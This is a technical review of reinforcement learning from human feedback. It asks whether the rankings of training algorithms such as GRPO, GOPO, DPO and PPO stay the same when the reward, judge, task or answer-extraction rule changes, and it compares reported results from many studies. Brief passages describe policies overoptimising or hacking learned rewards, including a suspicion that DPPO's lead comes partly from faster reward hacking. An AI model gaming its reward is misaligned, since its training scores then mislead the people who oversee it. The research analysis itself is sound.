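If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of eight ties, with all answers correct or all wrong, is under 1 per cent when p is one half and 66 per cent when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would tie on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards tied groups and samples more. This filter avoids a lot of wasted computation with a verifier, but would rarely apply with a reward model whose scores almost never tie exactly.

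Some learned rewards do produce ties, however. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found that language models scoring translations one at a time often gave several the same top score despite clear differences in quality. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. They addressed this with a reward model that ranks all the translations together.

### Replacing scores with ranks

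Labelers say which of two answers is better, not by how much, so a reward model's order may be more reliable than its gaps. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, built an algorithm on this idea. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) is GRPO with a different advantage:

advantage = 2 − 4(rank − 1) / (G − 1)

The best of G answers gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. Four answers with no tied scores always get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

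The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with each algorithm, using learned reward models and sampling eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers at matching stages of training, on TL;DR summaries and on UltraChat, a set of conversations. GOPO's win rates against GRPO ranged from 46 to 62 per cent. The table averages them over all reported checkpoints and sampling temperatures.

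| Model size | TL;DR | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| 4B | 53% | 53% |
| 8B | 57% | 53% |

GOPO's advantage over GRPO is small but fairly consistent, especially in summarising. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and at that point GPT-5 rated the two policies about equal. The repeated tests used new samples from the same trained policies, so they do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

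Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, also found that order can be more useful than a model's raw scores. They used a language model to compare answers and rewarded each answer by its place in the ranking. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 41.3 per cent with this reward and 35.8 per cent when the reward was the model's stated probability. They argue that a good reward should also reflect how much better one answer is than another. Yet one of their methods counts each answer's wins against the rest of its group, so eight answers in a consistent order always have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 wins, however close they are in quality.

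Ranking answers works badly when the rewards come from a verifier, because many answers get the same reward. If one answer in eight is right, the other seven tie, and GOPO's formula has no rule for ties. If the program breaks the ties arbitrarily, one wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.43 and another gets −2. If all eight answers are wrong, one of them gets 2, whereas GRPO would give them all 0.

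*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this noise by giving tied answers their average rank. But with right-or-wrong rewards, the ranks then add no information beyond the rewards themselves. If k of the G answers are right, each right answer gets 2(G − k)/(G − 1) and each wrong one gets −2k/(G − 1). These values are the rewards minus the group's mean, multiplied by 2G/(G − 1), so GOPO becomes REINFORCE with a baseline, apart from a constant factor. In the paper's mathematics experiments, which used a single seed, GRPO did slightly better than GOPO with a verifier and slightly worse with a learned reward.

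Their own algorithm, G3PO, ranks every answer that the verifier accepts above every answer it rejects, and uses a learned reward only to order answers with the same verdict. It averaged 42.1 per cent on seven mathematics tests, while GRPO averaged 39.5 with the best weighted sum of the same two rewards. These results also come from one seed, and G3PO depends heavily on the verifier, because a correct answer that the verifier rejects ranks below every answer it accepts.

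### How far each algorithm moves

An algorithm that moves the policy further gains more from a reliable reward and loses more from one that is easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning makes this concrete:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score at distance d from the starting policy, and β here is higher for a reward that is easier to exploit. Two hypothetical algorithms follow the same curve with α = 1, but a cautious one stops at d = 3 and the other continues to d = 8. These numbers are illustrative.

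| Reward | Cautious, d = 3 | Far-moving, d = 8 | Peak of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to exploit, β = 0.2 | 2.34 | 4.67 | d = 55 |
| Easier to exploit, β = 0.45 | 1.52 | 0.51 | d = 3.4 |

With the first reward, both algorithms stop well before the peak, so the one that goes further does better. With the second, that algorithm goes far past the peak, while the other stops close to it. Their ranking reverses when β is about 0.37.

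Real algorithms need not follow the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised a reward, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Tuning can also prevent this kind of reversal. If researchers tune both algorithms for each reward and select runs by a trustworthy evaluation score, they can find settings that stop near the peak. Selecting by training reward instead tends to favour runs that went past it.

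GOPO is an example of a faster-moving algorithm. With eight answers per prompt, its mean squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues found that its KL divergence rose more steeply. They compared the two algorithms after equal numbers of steps, so part of GOPO's lead may come from having moved further. The reward models they used rank highly on RewardBench, and moving faster could be a disadvantage with a weaker one.

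### Reward variance and learning speed

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how widely a reward spreads the scores of answers that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound that grows as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

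The scores from 0.90 to 0.93 have a variance of 0.000125, while one right answer in four gives a variance of 0.1875, which is 1,500 times as much. If all prompts were like these and nothing else differed, the lower bound would be about 11 times as long with the first reward. The theorem assumes exact gradients and does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number does not easily solve the problem, because it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. Doing so did not change the overall pattern in the team's preliminary experiments.

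A reward can rank every answer correctly and still have low variance. To test how this affects training, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a form of REINFORCE. One training reward kept the true order of all answers but shrank the gaps between their scores, so its variance was 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than a learned reward model with a variance of 0.63 that ordered only 66 per cent of pairs correctly. In the first two epochs, training on some of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on these models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

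Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-N. Unlike REINFORCE, best-of-N is unaffected by compressing the gaps between rewards, because the order of the answers stays the same. A benchmark with a limited training budget could therefore rank REINFORCE above best-of-N cloning when the reward has wide gaps, and below it when the gaps are narrow, even if both rewards order the answers identically.

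Across the six reward models in this experiment, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and the team had built one of them to be accurate but slow, which helps explain the negative correlation.

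Reward variance also depends on the policy. A verifier's reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of problems the policy solves, so the variance is 0.25 for a policy that solves half the problems and 0.0475 for one that solves 5 per cent. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward can train some starting policies quickly and others arbitrarily slowly, while a second reward does the reverse. Their construction uses two good answers. Each reward gives a high score to only one of them, and some policies learn slowly under that reward because they almost never write that answer.

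They found a milder version of this with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama models. The reward model that improved true reward the most depended on the starting model. The reward model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every starting model, and it raised training reward the most, but not true reward. A benchmark that starts every run from one SFT model, as Spangher and colleagues' did for each task, therefore tests each reward with only one starting policy, when another might suit that reward better.

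### Methods that never query the reward

Offline DPO learns from a fixed file of comparisons. If a benchmark replaces its reward model with ROUGE but keeps the file, offline DPO produces the same policy, apart from random variation. Its rank can still change. Suppose offline DPO has a win rate of 60 per cent against the SFT model, while PPO has 65 per cent when trained on the reward model and 55 per cent when trained on ROUGE. Switching to ROUGE then moves offline DPO above PPO.

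Changing the reward affects offline DPO only if someone uses the new reward to relabel the preference pairs or choose which to include. On one of Stiennon and colleagues' sets of summaries, ROUGE agreed with labelers on 57.7 per cent of pairs and the larger reward model on 70.8 per cent, so the two rewards must disagree on at least 13 per cent of the pairs. If their errors were independent, labelling the pairs with ROUGE instead of the reward model would reverse 47 per cent of the preferences.

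Even then, the reward would score only answers already in the file. A reward that works well on those answers but has faults elsewhere is therefore riskier for online algorithms than for offline ones, because online algorithms also use it to score new answers.

### When the order must stay the same

Changing the reward is certain to leave the ranking of algorithms the same only if the change affects none of the algorithms and the benchmark keeps the same evaluation score. The table lists changes that don't affect training, apart from random variation.

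| Algorithm | Harmless changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Any change that leaves the training pairs and their labels alone |
| Best-of-N cloning, online DPO | Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores for each prompt |
| GRPO | Multiplying the scores for each prompt by a positive number, or adding a constant |
| REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline | Adding a constant to the scores for each prompt |

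In a benchmark that includes all of these algorithms, the designer can safely add a constant to the rewards for each prompt. The designer can also safely multiply every reward by the same positive number if they multiply REINFORCE's KL weight by that number and divide its learning rate by it. GRPO needs neither adjustment. The changes are only approximately safe for PPO, because its extra network has to learn the new reward level before subtracting it.

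Potential-based shaping, another well-known safe change, adds bonuses at intermediate steps that cancel out over a whole answer, except for a term that depends on the starting point. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) notes that shaping preserves the best policy and proves that it also preserves the order of other policies if they share the same distribution of starting points, which in a benchmark means the same prompts. Although this ranking of finished policies is preserved, training with the shaped reward may still produce different policies, since most runs stop before they reach the best one.

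Replacing an overlap score with a learned reward model meets none of these conditions, unless the benchmark contains only offline methods. The two rewards can rank the same answers in opposite orders, as they did with the first pair of roommate summaries. The ranking of the algorithms could then reverse, but it might not, because the new reward may help or hurt all of them by similar amounts.

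## Do experiments show rankings reversing when the reward changes?

Few experiments directly test whether rankings reverse when the reward changes. Most compare one learned reward with another, or change the judge or the task along with the training reward. The study with the strongest evidence that rankings stay the same also includes a reversal.

### Human and simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was designed to let researchers develop RLHF algorithms without paying people for every comparison. It uses thirteen simulated annotators, built from OpenAI language models with varied prompts, at about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. It also reverses a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

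The team ran each method twice from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. Simulated annotators labelled the training pairs and judged the finished models in one run, and people did both in the other. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

| Method | Simulated feedback and judges | Human feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
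| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on best-of-N answers, much as best-of-N cloning does. Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each labelled pair.

Only the two SFT models swap places, so the Spearman correlation is 0.94. Dubois and colleagues give 0.98 as their main figure, which includes models they did not train. Two of these, GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA model, score so far from the rest that nearly any judge would rank them correctly.

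The SFT models use no preference labels, so only four methods test the effect of changing the feedback. Those four ranked in the same order under both kinds of feedback, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. But the simulated judges put PPO only 1.8 points ahead of best-of-1024, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 2.5 points.

The ranking reversed when Dubois and colleagues replaced the noisy pool of annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt. This annotator agreed with people about as often as another person did, so checking its agreement rate would not have revealed the problem. Best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO under this annotator, but with human feedback PPO had the higher win rate, 55.1 per cent against 50.7.

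The likely cause is that GPT-4's labels were too consistent. A single annotation differed from the majority of three others 35 per cent of the time for people, 43 per cent for the simulated training labels and only 10 per cent for GPT-4. With human labels or the noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as each method pushed the reward higher. With GPT-4's labels they did not fall, so searching 1,024 answers for the highest score carried little risk.

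Reversing a quarter of the labels at random does not change which answer is preferred on average. If annotators would choose answer A over B 80 per cent of the time, the reversals reduce this to 65 per cent, and A's lead in Bradley–Terry score shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. Dubois and colleagues hypothesise that, with only 10,000 labelled pairs, a reward model trained on noisier labels makes more mistakes, and best-of-1024 sampling is likely to pick answers that the model overrates. In their follow-up tests, overoptimisation also seemed to occur with random reversals alone, and was strongest when they combined reversals with the thirteen annotators.

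In both of these comparisons the judge changed together with the training labels. A smaller test kept people as the judges throughout:

| Policy | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting SFT model | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 43% |

PPO's lead over the SFT model falls from 11 points to 6 and then disappears, although the simulated judges had put PPO 10 points ahead. A benchmark that uses simulated annotators for both the labels and the judgments can therefore reproduce the human ranking even though people see no improvement in the policy it trained.

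All of these rewards are neural networks trained on preferences, so the reversal is only indirect evidence about rule-based rewards. It shows that noise in a learned reward can change which method wins. An overlap score could help best-of-N because it is perfectly consistent, as GPT-4 nearly was, but it could also hurt because it makes systematic errors that more search would exploit.

### One set of algorithms with a verifier and a reward model

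Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, come closer to comparing a rule-based reward with a learned one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a rule-based verifier, and separately on user requests with an 8-billion-parameter learned reward model.

The experiments used GRPO and offline, online and semi-online DPO. In semi-online DPO, the model that writes the answers is refreshed only every 5 to 100 updates.

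Offline DPO scored lowest of the trained models with both rewards. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, it solved 53.7 per cent, up from 47.4 before training. GRPO and the online and semi-online forms of DPO all scored between 57.2 and 58.9, but the standard errors were more than a point, so these scores don't reliably rank them.

The differences were larger with the learned reward. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, judged the same policies.

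| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO leads GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. This would fit the idea that an algorithm that uses only the order of the scores suits a learned reward better than one that also uses the gaps between them. But the verifier and reward-model experiments also used different tasks, and Lanchantin and colleagues built DPO's pairs differently in each. They paired a random right answer with a random wrong one when using the verifier, and the highest-scoring answer with the lowest when using the reward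 model.

The reversal on Arena-Hard is cleaner because only the judge changes. Online DPO beats GRPO by 3.7 points with GPT-4 as the judge and loses by 3.9 with GPT-4o, and both gaps exceed the reported margins of error. The two judges' rankings of the five methods have a Spearman correlation of 0.5. The correlation was 0.98 in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, but both scorers were Gemma models and the eighteen algorithms included some very weak ones.

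The most stable result is that offline DPO ranks last. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that many other comparisons also find online methods ahead of offline ones. This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information than the preference data it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, online and offline training reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

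They find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn to judge from limited data, and online training has to search only among policies that do well by that simple standard. They argue that the same reasoning extends to verifiers. If so, replacing a reward model with a rule should seldom move offline methods to the top of the ranking on tasks where answers are easier to check than to write. The reasoning gives little basis for predicting how online methods would rank against each other.

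A newer comparison also suggests that rankings are somewhat stable when the reward changes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces DPPO, a policy-gradient method, and tests it first with verifiable rewards, then with a learned reward model. It reports that DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further than GRPO in two combinations of model and data. Some of this lead could come from faster reward hacking, because the comparison uses the training reward to measure success. However, the DPPO policy's win rate of about 80 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 makes severe hacking unlikely.

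### PPO and DPO with different reward models

Offline DPO never queries the reward, so it is a fixed baseline for comparing PPO with different reward models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. They averaged results over eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

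They first trained both algorithms on each of five preference datasets. PPO used a reward model built from the same data that DPO learned from directly. PPO had a higher average score with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

The ranking of PPO and DPO was less stable across skills. PPO scored higher on coding with all five datasets, while DPO scored higher on truthfulness with four of them, once by 8 points.

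They then kept one dataset, UltraFeedback, and trained PPO with four reward models, which had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback or a mixture of six datasets. They also tried two sets of training prompts, one with extra mathematics and coding questions. DPO trained on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0.

| PPO's reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | Prompts with more maths and code |
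|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 |

PPO beats DPO in seven of the eight comparisons and trails by 0.1 in the eighth. Changing the reward model while keeping the same prompts moved PPO's average by at most 1.5 points, and a change of that size could reverse the ranking only if the two methods' scores were very close.

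The best reward model depended on the algorithm. The 13B model trained on UltraFeedback came last of the four when the team used the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, but second when they used PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. Best-of-16 was scored on fewer tests and the PPO differences are small, but the result suggests that a designer who picks a reward by its best-of-N performance may favour best-of-N methods.

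Changing the prompts had a much larger effect when Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO averaged 64.1. PPO with a 70B reward model averaged 65.8 on UltraFeedback prompts but 58.9 on the prompts with more mathematics and code, below the SFT model's 61.3. About half of the fall came from reasoning, where the score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6, and most of the rest came from truthfulness and coding. The 58.9 comes from a single run, which may have failed. Ivison and colleagues write that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but in their table DPO beats only that one of the three PPO runs.

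Their four 13B and 70B reward models all started from Tülu 2, as the policy did, so the test may understate how much a reward model can matter. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLHF can give significantly worse results when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages, even if the reward model scores well on a benchmark of reward models. Such a mismatch would lower only PPO's score, and PPO leads by only about a point, so it could easily lose first place.

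### Model size, task and answer extraction

Li's study, described earlier for its comparison of DPO variants, also contains the largest reversal. Li trained Qwen models of four sizes with up to eight algorithms and tested them on GSM8K, the set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. One of the algorithms was SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the SFT model, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, and trains the model to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

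SimPO solved 38.7 per cent of the problems at 1.5 billion parameters, the lowest score among the methods that train on fixed data, but came first at 7 billion with 85.8 per cent. The rankings of the five methods tested at both sizes have a Spearman correlation of −0.9, close to a complete reversal. One version of GRPO failed at 1.5 billion, solving only 5 per cent of the problems. Another version came first at that size but is missing from the 7-billion comparison because each of its runs needed two graphics processors.

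The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed, so Li considered whether the training method explained the reversal. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave similar results, and SimPO did worse than the untrained model with both. Li therefore attributes the reversal to scale.

However, the rule used to extract answers explains much of SimPO's rise. The scores above come from a strict rule, which counts an answer only if the model gives it in the required format. Li also reports scores under a flexible rule, which can find numbers outside that format.

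| Algorithm | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With the strict rule, SimPO beats SFT by 9.4 points at 7 billion parameters. With the flexible rule, the lead is 0.7 points, less than the sampling error on 1,319 problems, and SimPO drops from first to fourth. The models and their answers are the same under both rules. This closely matches Gupta and Joshi's warning that answer extraction can shift scores by up to 10 points.

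Neither rule gives the true accuracy. SimPO scores lower with the flexible rule, so that rule must sometimes pick the wrong number from a response that contains a correctly marked answer. Counting a response as correct if either rule finds the right answer would give SimPO at least 85.8 per cent, DPO at least 85.0 and SFT at least 80.3. SimPO might still come first, but its lead over DPO could be negligible.

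Some of the changes in ranking with model size remain under the flexible rule. SFT falls from first at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion, and DPO rises from fourth to first.

At 3 billion parameters, SFT raises the score under the strict rule from 10.7 to 18.0 per cent but lowers it under the flexible rule from 62.9 to 44.3 per cent, so the choice of rule determines whether training helped. The untrained model scores much lower under the strict rule because it usually solves the problem and ignores the format.

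The 7-billion-parameter results also come from effectively one run per algorithm. Li found that a bug fed the data in the same order whatever the random seed, so runs with different seeds were identical. After fixing this, Li reran the smaller models but not the 7-billion ones. At 1.5 billion, SimPO's average fell from 43.4 to 38.7 per cent. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion is smaller than that change and within the test's sampling error.

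Li reports another reversal between tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO falls from first on GSM8K to fourth of five on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, while SimPO rises from last to second. But the five MATH scores all lie between 26.5 and 27.0 per cent. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of a difference is about 0.9 points, larger than the whole range. The models were trained on GSM8K problems, and the differences between algorithms were no longer distinguishable from chance on MATH.

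Li changed the extraction rule only for evaluation and did not vary the training reward. A training reward that used the same strict rule would also reward the policy for its formatting.

### Robots trained on programmed and learned rewards

The most direct comparisons come from control tasks, in which a policy moves a simulated robot. These tasks already have a programmed reward, such as one for moving forward without falling. Researchers can train the policy with that reward or with a reward model trained on annotators' choices between clips of the robot.

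*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using simulated annotators with different flaws. Each annotator was a program that judged pairs of clips by the hidden programmed reward. One gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, one chose at random with odds that depended on the rewards, and one gave most weight to the end of the clip. Others skipped pairs of poor clips or called clips with similar rewards equal.

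PEBBLE did better than the other algorithm in most cases over ten runs each, although both often did badly when the annotator gave wrong answers. The ranking was therefore fairly robust to noise, at least for two algorithms with a large difference between them. Every reward in this comparison was learned, and no person supplied a label.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) trained three algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, on existing recordings of robot behaviour. The team labelled each step with a reward from either the original program or a model trained on comparisons. Some comparisons came from a script based on the program, and others came from about 100 crowdworkers. For each source of comparisons, the team trained two reward models, a simple network and a transformer.

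The final score always came from the programmed reward, so only the training reward changed. The table gives averages over nine tasks with running and hopping robots and nine with a robotic hand. Each result uses three seeds.

| Training reward | Running: IQL | Running: CQL | Running: TD3BC | Hand: IQL | Hand: CQL | Hand: TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 81.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 59.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 |
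| Scripted labels, simple network | 73.7 | 50.9 | 74.8 | 53.5 | 42.4 | 2.6 |
| Scripted labels, transformer | 69.9 | 52.1 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 41.6 | 5.4 |
| Crowd labels, simple network | 73.3 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 49.3 | 40.2 | 1.8 |
| Crowd labels, transformer | 69.1 | 55.7 | 71.8 | 54.1 | 42.2 | 5.6 |

On the running tasks, IQL ranks first with the rule-based reward, but TD3BC overtakes it with two of the four learned rewards, by 1.1 and 2.7 points. With three seeds, these reversals are weak evidence. IQL stays first on the hand tasks and on a third group, in which a robot navigates a maze. On the maze tasks, the full ranking is the same with all five rewards.

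The order of CQL and TD3BC changes more consistently. On the running tasks, CQL beats TD3BC with the programmed reward but loses to it with every learned reward, by up to 24 points. On the hand tasks, CQL loses with the programmed reward but wins by at least 36 points with every learned reward, so neither algorithm is better suited to learned rewards in general.

These reversals appear with scripted labels as well as crowd labels. The scripted labels come from the programmed reward, so human disagreement with that reward cannot be the whole cause. Converting the programmed reward into comparisons and training a neural network on them was enough to change the ranking.

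Part of the effect may come from tuning. CQL's gain on the hand tasks comes almost entirely from three tasks on which it scored near zero with the programmed reward and over 100 with the learned rewards. On one hopping task, its score fell from 95 to about 2 with three of the four learned rewards. The very low scores look like training runs that failed completely. Yuan and colleagues took their settings from an existing library and do not describe tuning them separately for each reward, so better settings might have prevented some of the failures.

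The published results also seem to contain a copying error. With the programmed reward, TD3BC's scores on all three tasks with one walking robot match IQL's to two decimal places. Without these tasks in the averages, CQL still beats TD3BC with the programmed reward, by 73.5 to 68.3, and loses to it with each learned reward, by 9 to 21 points. IQL then loses first place only when the reward comes from the transformer trained on crowd labels.

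### What each comparison changed

The table lists what changed in each comparison and whether a different method came first. For Li's comparison of model sizes, the table includes only the five methods tested at both sizes.

| Comparison | Training reward | Evaluation score | Task | Scale | Did first place change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, people to noisy simulation | Learned to learned | Changed | Same | Same | No, PPO stayed first |
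| Dubois and colleagues, people to one GPT-4 prompt | Learned to learned | Changed | Same | Same | Yes, from PPO to best-of-1024 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths to user requests | Rule to learned | Changed | Changed | Same | Unclear, near tie on maths |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Arena-Hard | Same | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | Same | Same | Yes, from online DPO to GRPO |
| Ivison and colleagues, four reward models | Learned to learned | Same | Same | Same | No on UltraFeedback prompts |
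| Li, 1.5B to 7B | Same | Same | Same | Changed | Yes, from SFT to SimPO |
| Li, GSM8K to MATH at 1.5B | Same | Changed | Changed | Same | Yes, but within sampling error |
| Li, answer extraction at 7B | Same | Strict to flexible | Same | Same | Yes, from SimPO to DPO |
| Lee and colleagues, scripted annotators | Learned to learned | Same | Same | Same | Not in most cases |
| Yuan and colleagues, running tasks | Program to learned | Same | Same | Same | With two of four learned rewards |
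| Yuan and colleagues, hand and maze tasks | Program to learned | Same | Same | Same | No, IQL stayed first |

Only Yuan and colleagues isolated the change from a programmed reward to a learned one, and they did so with robots and recorded data. None of these studies did the same for language models. Lanchantin and colleagues changed the task along with the reward. Spangher and colleagues trained the policies needed for this comparison on summarisation, but published no win rates for those trained on the rule-based reward.

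## How should a benchmark choose its reward and test its ranking?

To make the comparison that is missing for language models, a designer needs at least one rule-based reward and one learned reward model. The designer can pick the reward model that agrees best with known preferences. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model this way takes about eight minutes, while training one policy on it can take days. However, the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments suggested that agreement with known preferences is more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones.

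### Accuracy and the trained policy

For most prompts, RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four answers and checks whether the one right answer scores highest, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from one SFT model. Across the reward models, the average result on seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

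They then trained the same SFT model with PPO on 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
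| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the two scores is 0.72, but without the three reward models that the team had deliberately spoiled, it is −0.72. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score also gave the top best-of-N result of the 17, yet its PPO policy was hardly better than the SFT model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that accuracy usually predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts PPO results. Best-of-N only selects from answers the SFT model already writes, whereas PPO moves the policy towards new ones.

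*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward model benchmarks predict how people rate the trained policies. The researchers had nine reward models label answers to 8,000 prompts, trained a Llama model on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies from Chatbot Arena users. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests reward models on a separate set of human votes and on questions with checkable answers. Its best measure, accuracy on that separate set of votes, had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' ratings, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

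With only nine policies, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The team also chose this measure after comparing many, and the best result from many comparisons tends to be an overestimate. Four of the nine policies had slightly lower ratings than the model they started from, including the policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

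### Counting only harmful errors

Accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, but some do not affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that policy-gradient training generally makes an answer less likely if it scores below the policy's average, so how far below matters little. An error can even help. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for the best answer, which is rare, 0.8 for a common mediocre answer, and −1 for the rest. With correct rewards, the policy first learns the mediocre answer and may keep giving it for a long time, because it almost never samples the best one. A reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay.

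Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correctly ranked if

r(rejected) < max{r(preferred), average reward of the policy's answers to the prompt}

If a reward model scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts an error. Harm-aware accuracy counts that error if the policy's answers score 0.1 on average, but not if they score 0.6. Harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

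Shang and colleagues trained four policies on each of 13 reward models, using a form of REINFORCE and three seeds, and took ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The table gives Spearman correlations, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the gain in true reward.

| Starting policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama, 1B | −0.11 | 0.39 |
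| OLMo, 1B | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen, 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The new measure helps with the two Llama models and makes almost no difference with the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the correlations is that high.

The results for one reward model show why no single score could work for every policy. It ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly, the sixth-best result, and produced the largest gain in true reward for OLMo but the smallest for the other three policies. A GPT judge preferred the trained OLMo policy to its starting model on 63 per cent of prompts, but preferred the smaller trained Llama policy to its starting model on fewer than 1 per cent.

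The choice of test prompts matters too. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, it correlated negatively with the policies' gains. Razin and colleagues had warned that accuracy may mislead when the test answers differ from those the policy writes. For reward models that explain their verdicts, *R-Align* (2026) reports that a score that also checks the explanations had a correlation of 0.95 with RLHF results on one dataset. Each of these studies used only one or two ways of optimising the reward, so none shows that a measure would work for every algorithm in a benchmark.

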